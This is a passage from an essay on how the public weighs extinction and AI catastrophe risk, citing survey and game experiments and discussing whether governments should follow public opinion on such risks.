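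Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, they first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but those people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than anyone else did. In the other, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for people who had no training.

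This could mean that people have thought about their priorities and hold them for other reasons, such as a duty to help those who are suffering now. The priorities could also be habits that arithmetic doesn't change. People may also doubt that more money would do much good. In one survey, 92% believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they could believe this and still think it couldn't reduce the risk much.

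A low priority may also reflect a problem of cooperation. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, each of six players received €40 and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. If all six gave €20, each would keep €20 for certain, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, although every player had a strong interest in avoiding the loss. In later versions, players who could talk to one another did much better.

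### How much risk from AI people would accept

People seem much more cautious in surveys about artificial intelligence. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. A person with 40 years left who cared only about maximizing their expected years of life would accept up to a 33% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in exchange for the longer lifespan alone.

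In the same survey, 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Bostrom's formula for the interests of people now alive favors launching at once with those figures, because he assumes that a successful launch would let people live for about 1,400 years. Häggström's suspicion that most people would reject such gambles looks fairly well founded.

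These answers may not mean that people give extra weight to everyone dying together. A 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and most people would presumably also refuse the same benefits if 80 million people were certain to die. Researchers would have to ask both questions and compare the answers to find out whether people give extinction extra weight. Some people may also have refused because they didn't believe in the benefits. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

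In polls, many Americans say they fear that AI could destroy humanity, but few treat it as a priority. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A few months earlier, 27% of voters in another poll said AI was likely to cause extinction. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. When researchers tested political messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best.

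The form of the question matters here too. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. Climate change appeared on 58% of the lists and AI on 9%. But rewording a question does not always change the answers. In 2023 the polling company YouGov worried that its question had led Americans to take the danger from AI for granted, so it asked again with different wording. The results were almost identical, with 46% at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

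### Whether governments should follow public attitudes

These findings have implications for policy only with a premise such as "a government should act on what its citizens want". With that premise, they undermine a common argument for extra caution. Dutch regulators say they square the number of deaths in their limit for large accidents because the public dislikes accidents with many victims. Unless the Dutch are unusual, a regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would have to stop squaring the number of deaths.

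The best argument for following public opinion is that somebody's attitude to risk has to prevail, and nobody has special expertise in how much a catastrophe should count. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that the intuitions of philosophers and economists are a good guide for a whole society. For AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that the decision will probably be made by a few political leaders and company executives, who seem exceptionally willing to take existential risks and may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. Ignoring the public would mean adopting their attitudes instead. Coleman and colleagues point out that citizens may also resist policies whose reasons they don't share.

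The case against relying on public opinion is strongest on factual questions. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* comments on the Politico poll that majority opinion is not a good proxy for reality on whether AI will destroy humanity. Estimates also differ widely between groups. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate among people attending a Harvard event was about 50% beforehand, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%. Much of the gap may exist because the audience had chosen to attend and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier, but a government could hardly base its forecasts on the audience's 50%.

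Citizens have a better claim to decide how much a risk should matter, but a government still has to know which of their answers to follow. If most people choose the gamble when they read about deaths and the sure option when they read about survivors, whoever writes the question decides the policy. A fairer procedure would show people both descriptions, along with the number of deaths each option implies, and let them revise their answers. Some answers would probably stay the same. The people who gave every islander the same dose could defend their choice as fair, and they would have no reason to change it on learning that the expected toll was the same. Someone who demanded 100,000 saved lives from one institute and 9,000 from another might well be embarrassed to see the two answers together.

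A government could also look for preferences that recur in differently worded surveys. Australians supported a ten-year delay to advanced AI by a wide margin. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans favored a pause in AI development and 31% opposed one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published the same week, most respondents wanted to slow development but not stop it. People in all three surveys leaned toward slower development, which gives a democratic government some reason to slow it. It is less clear by how much, because the surveys offered different choices and only the Australian one attached a probability of catastrophe to the delay.
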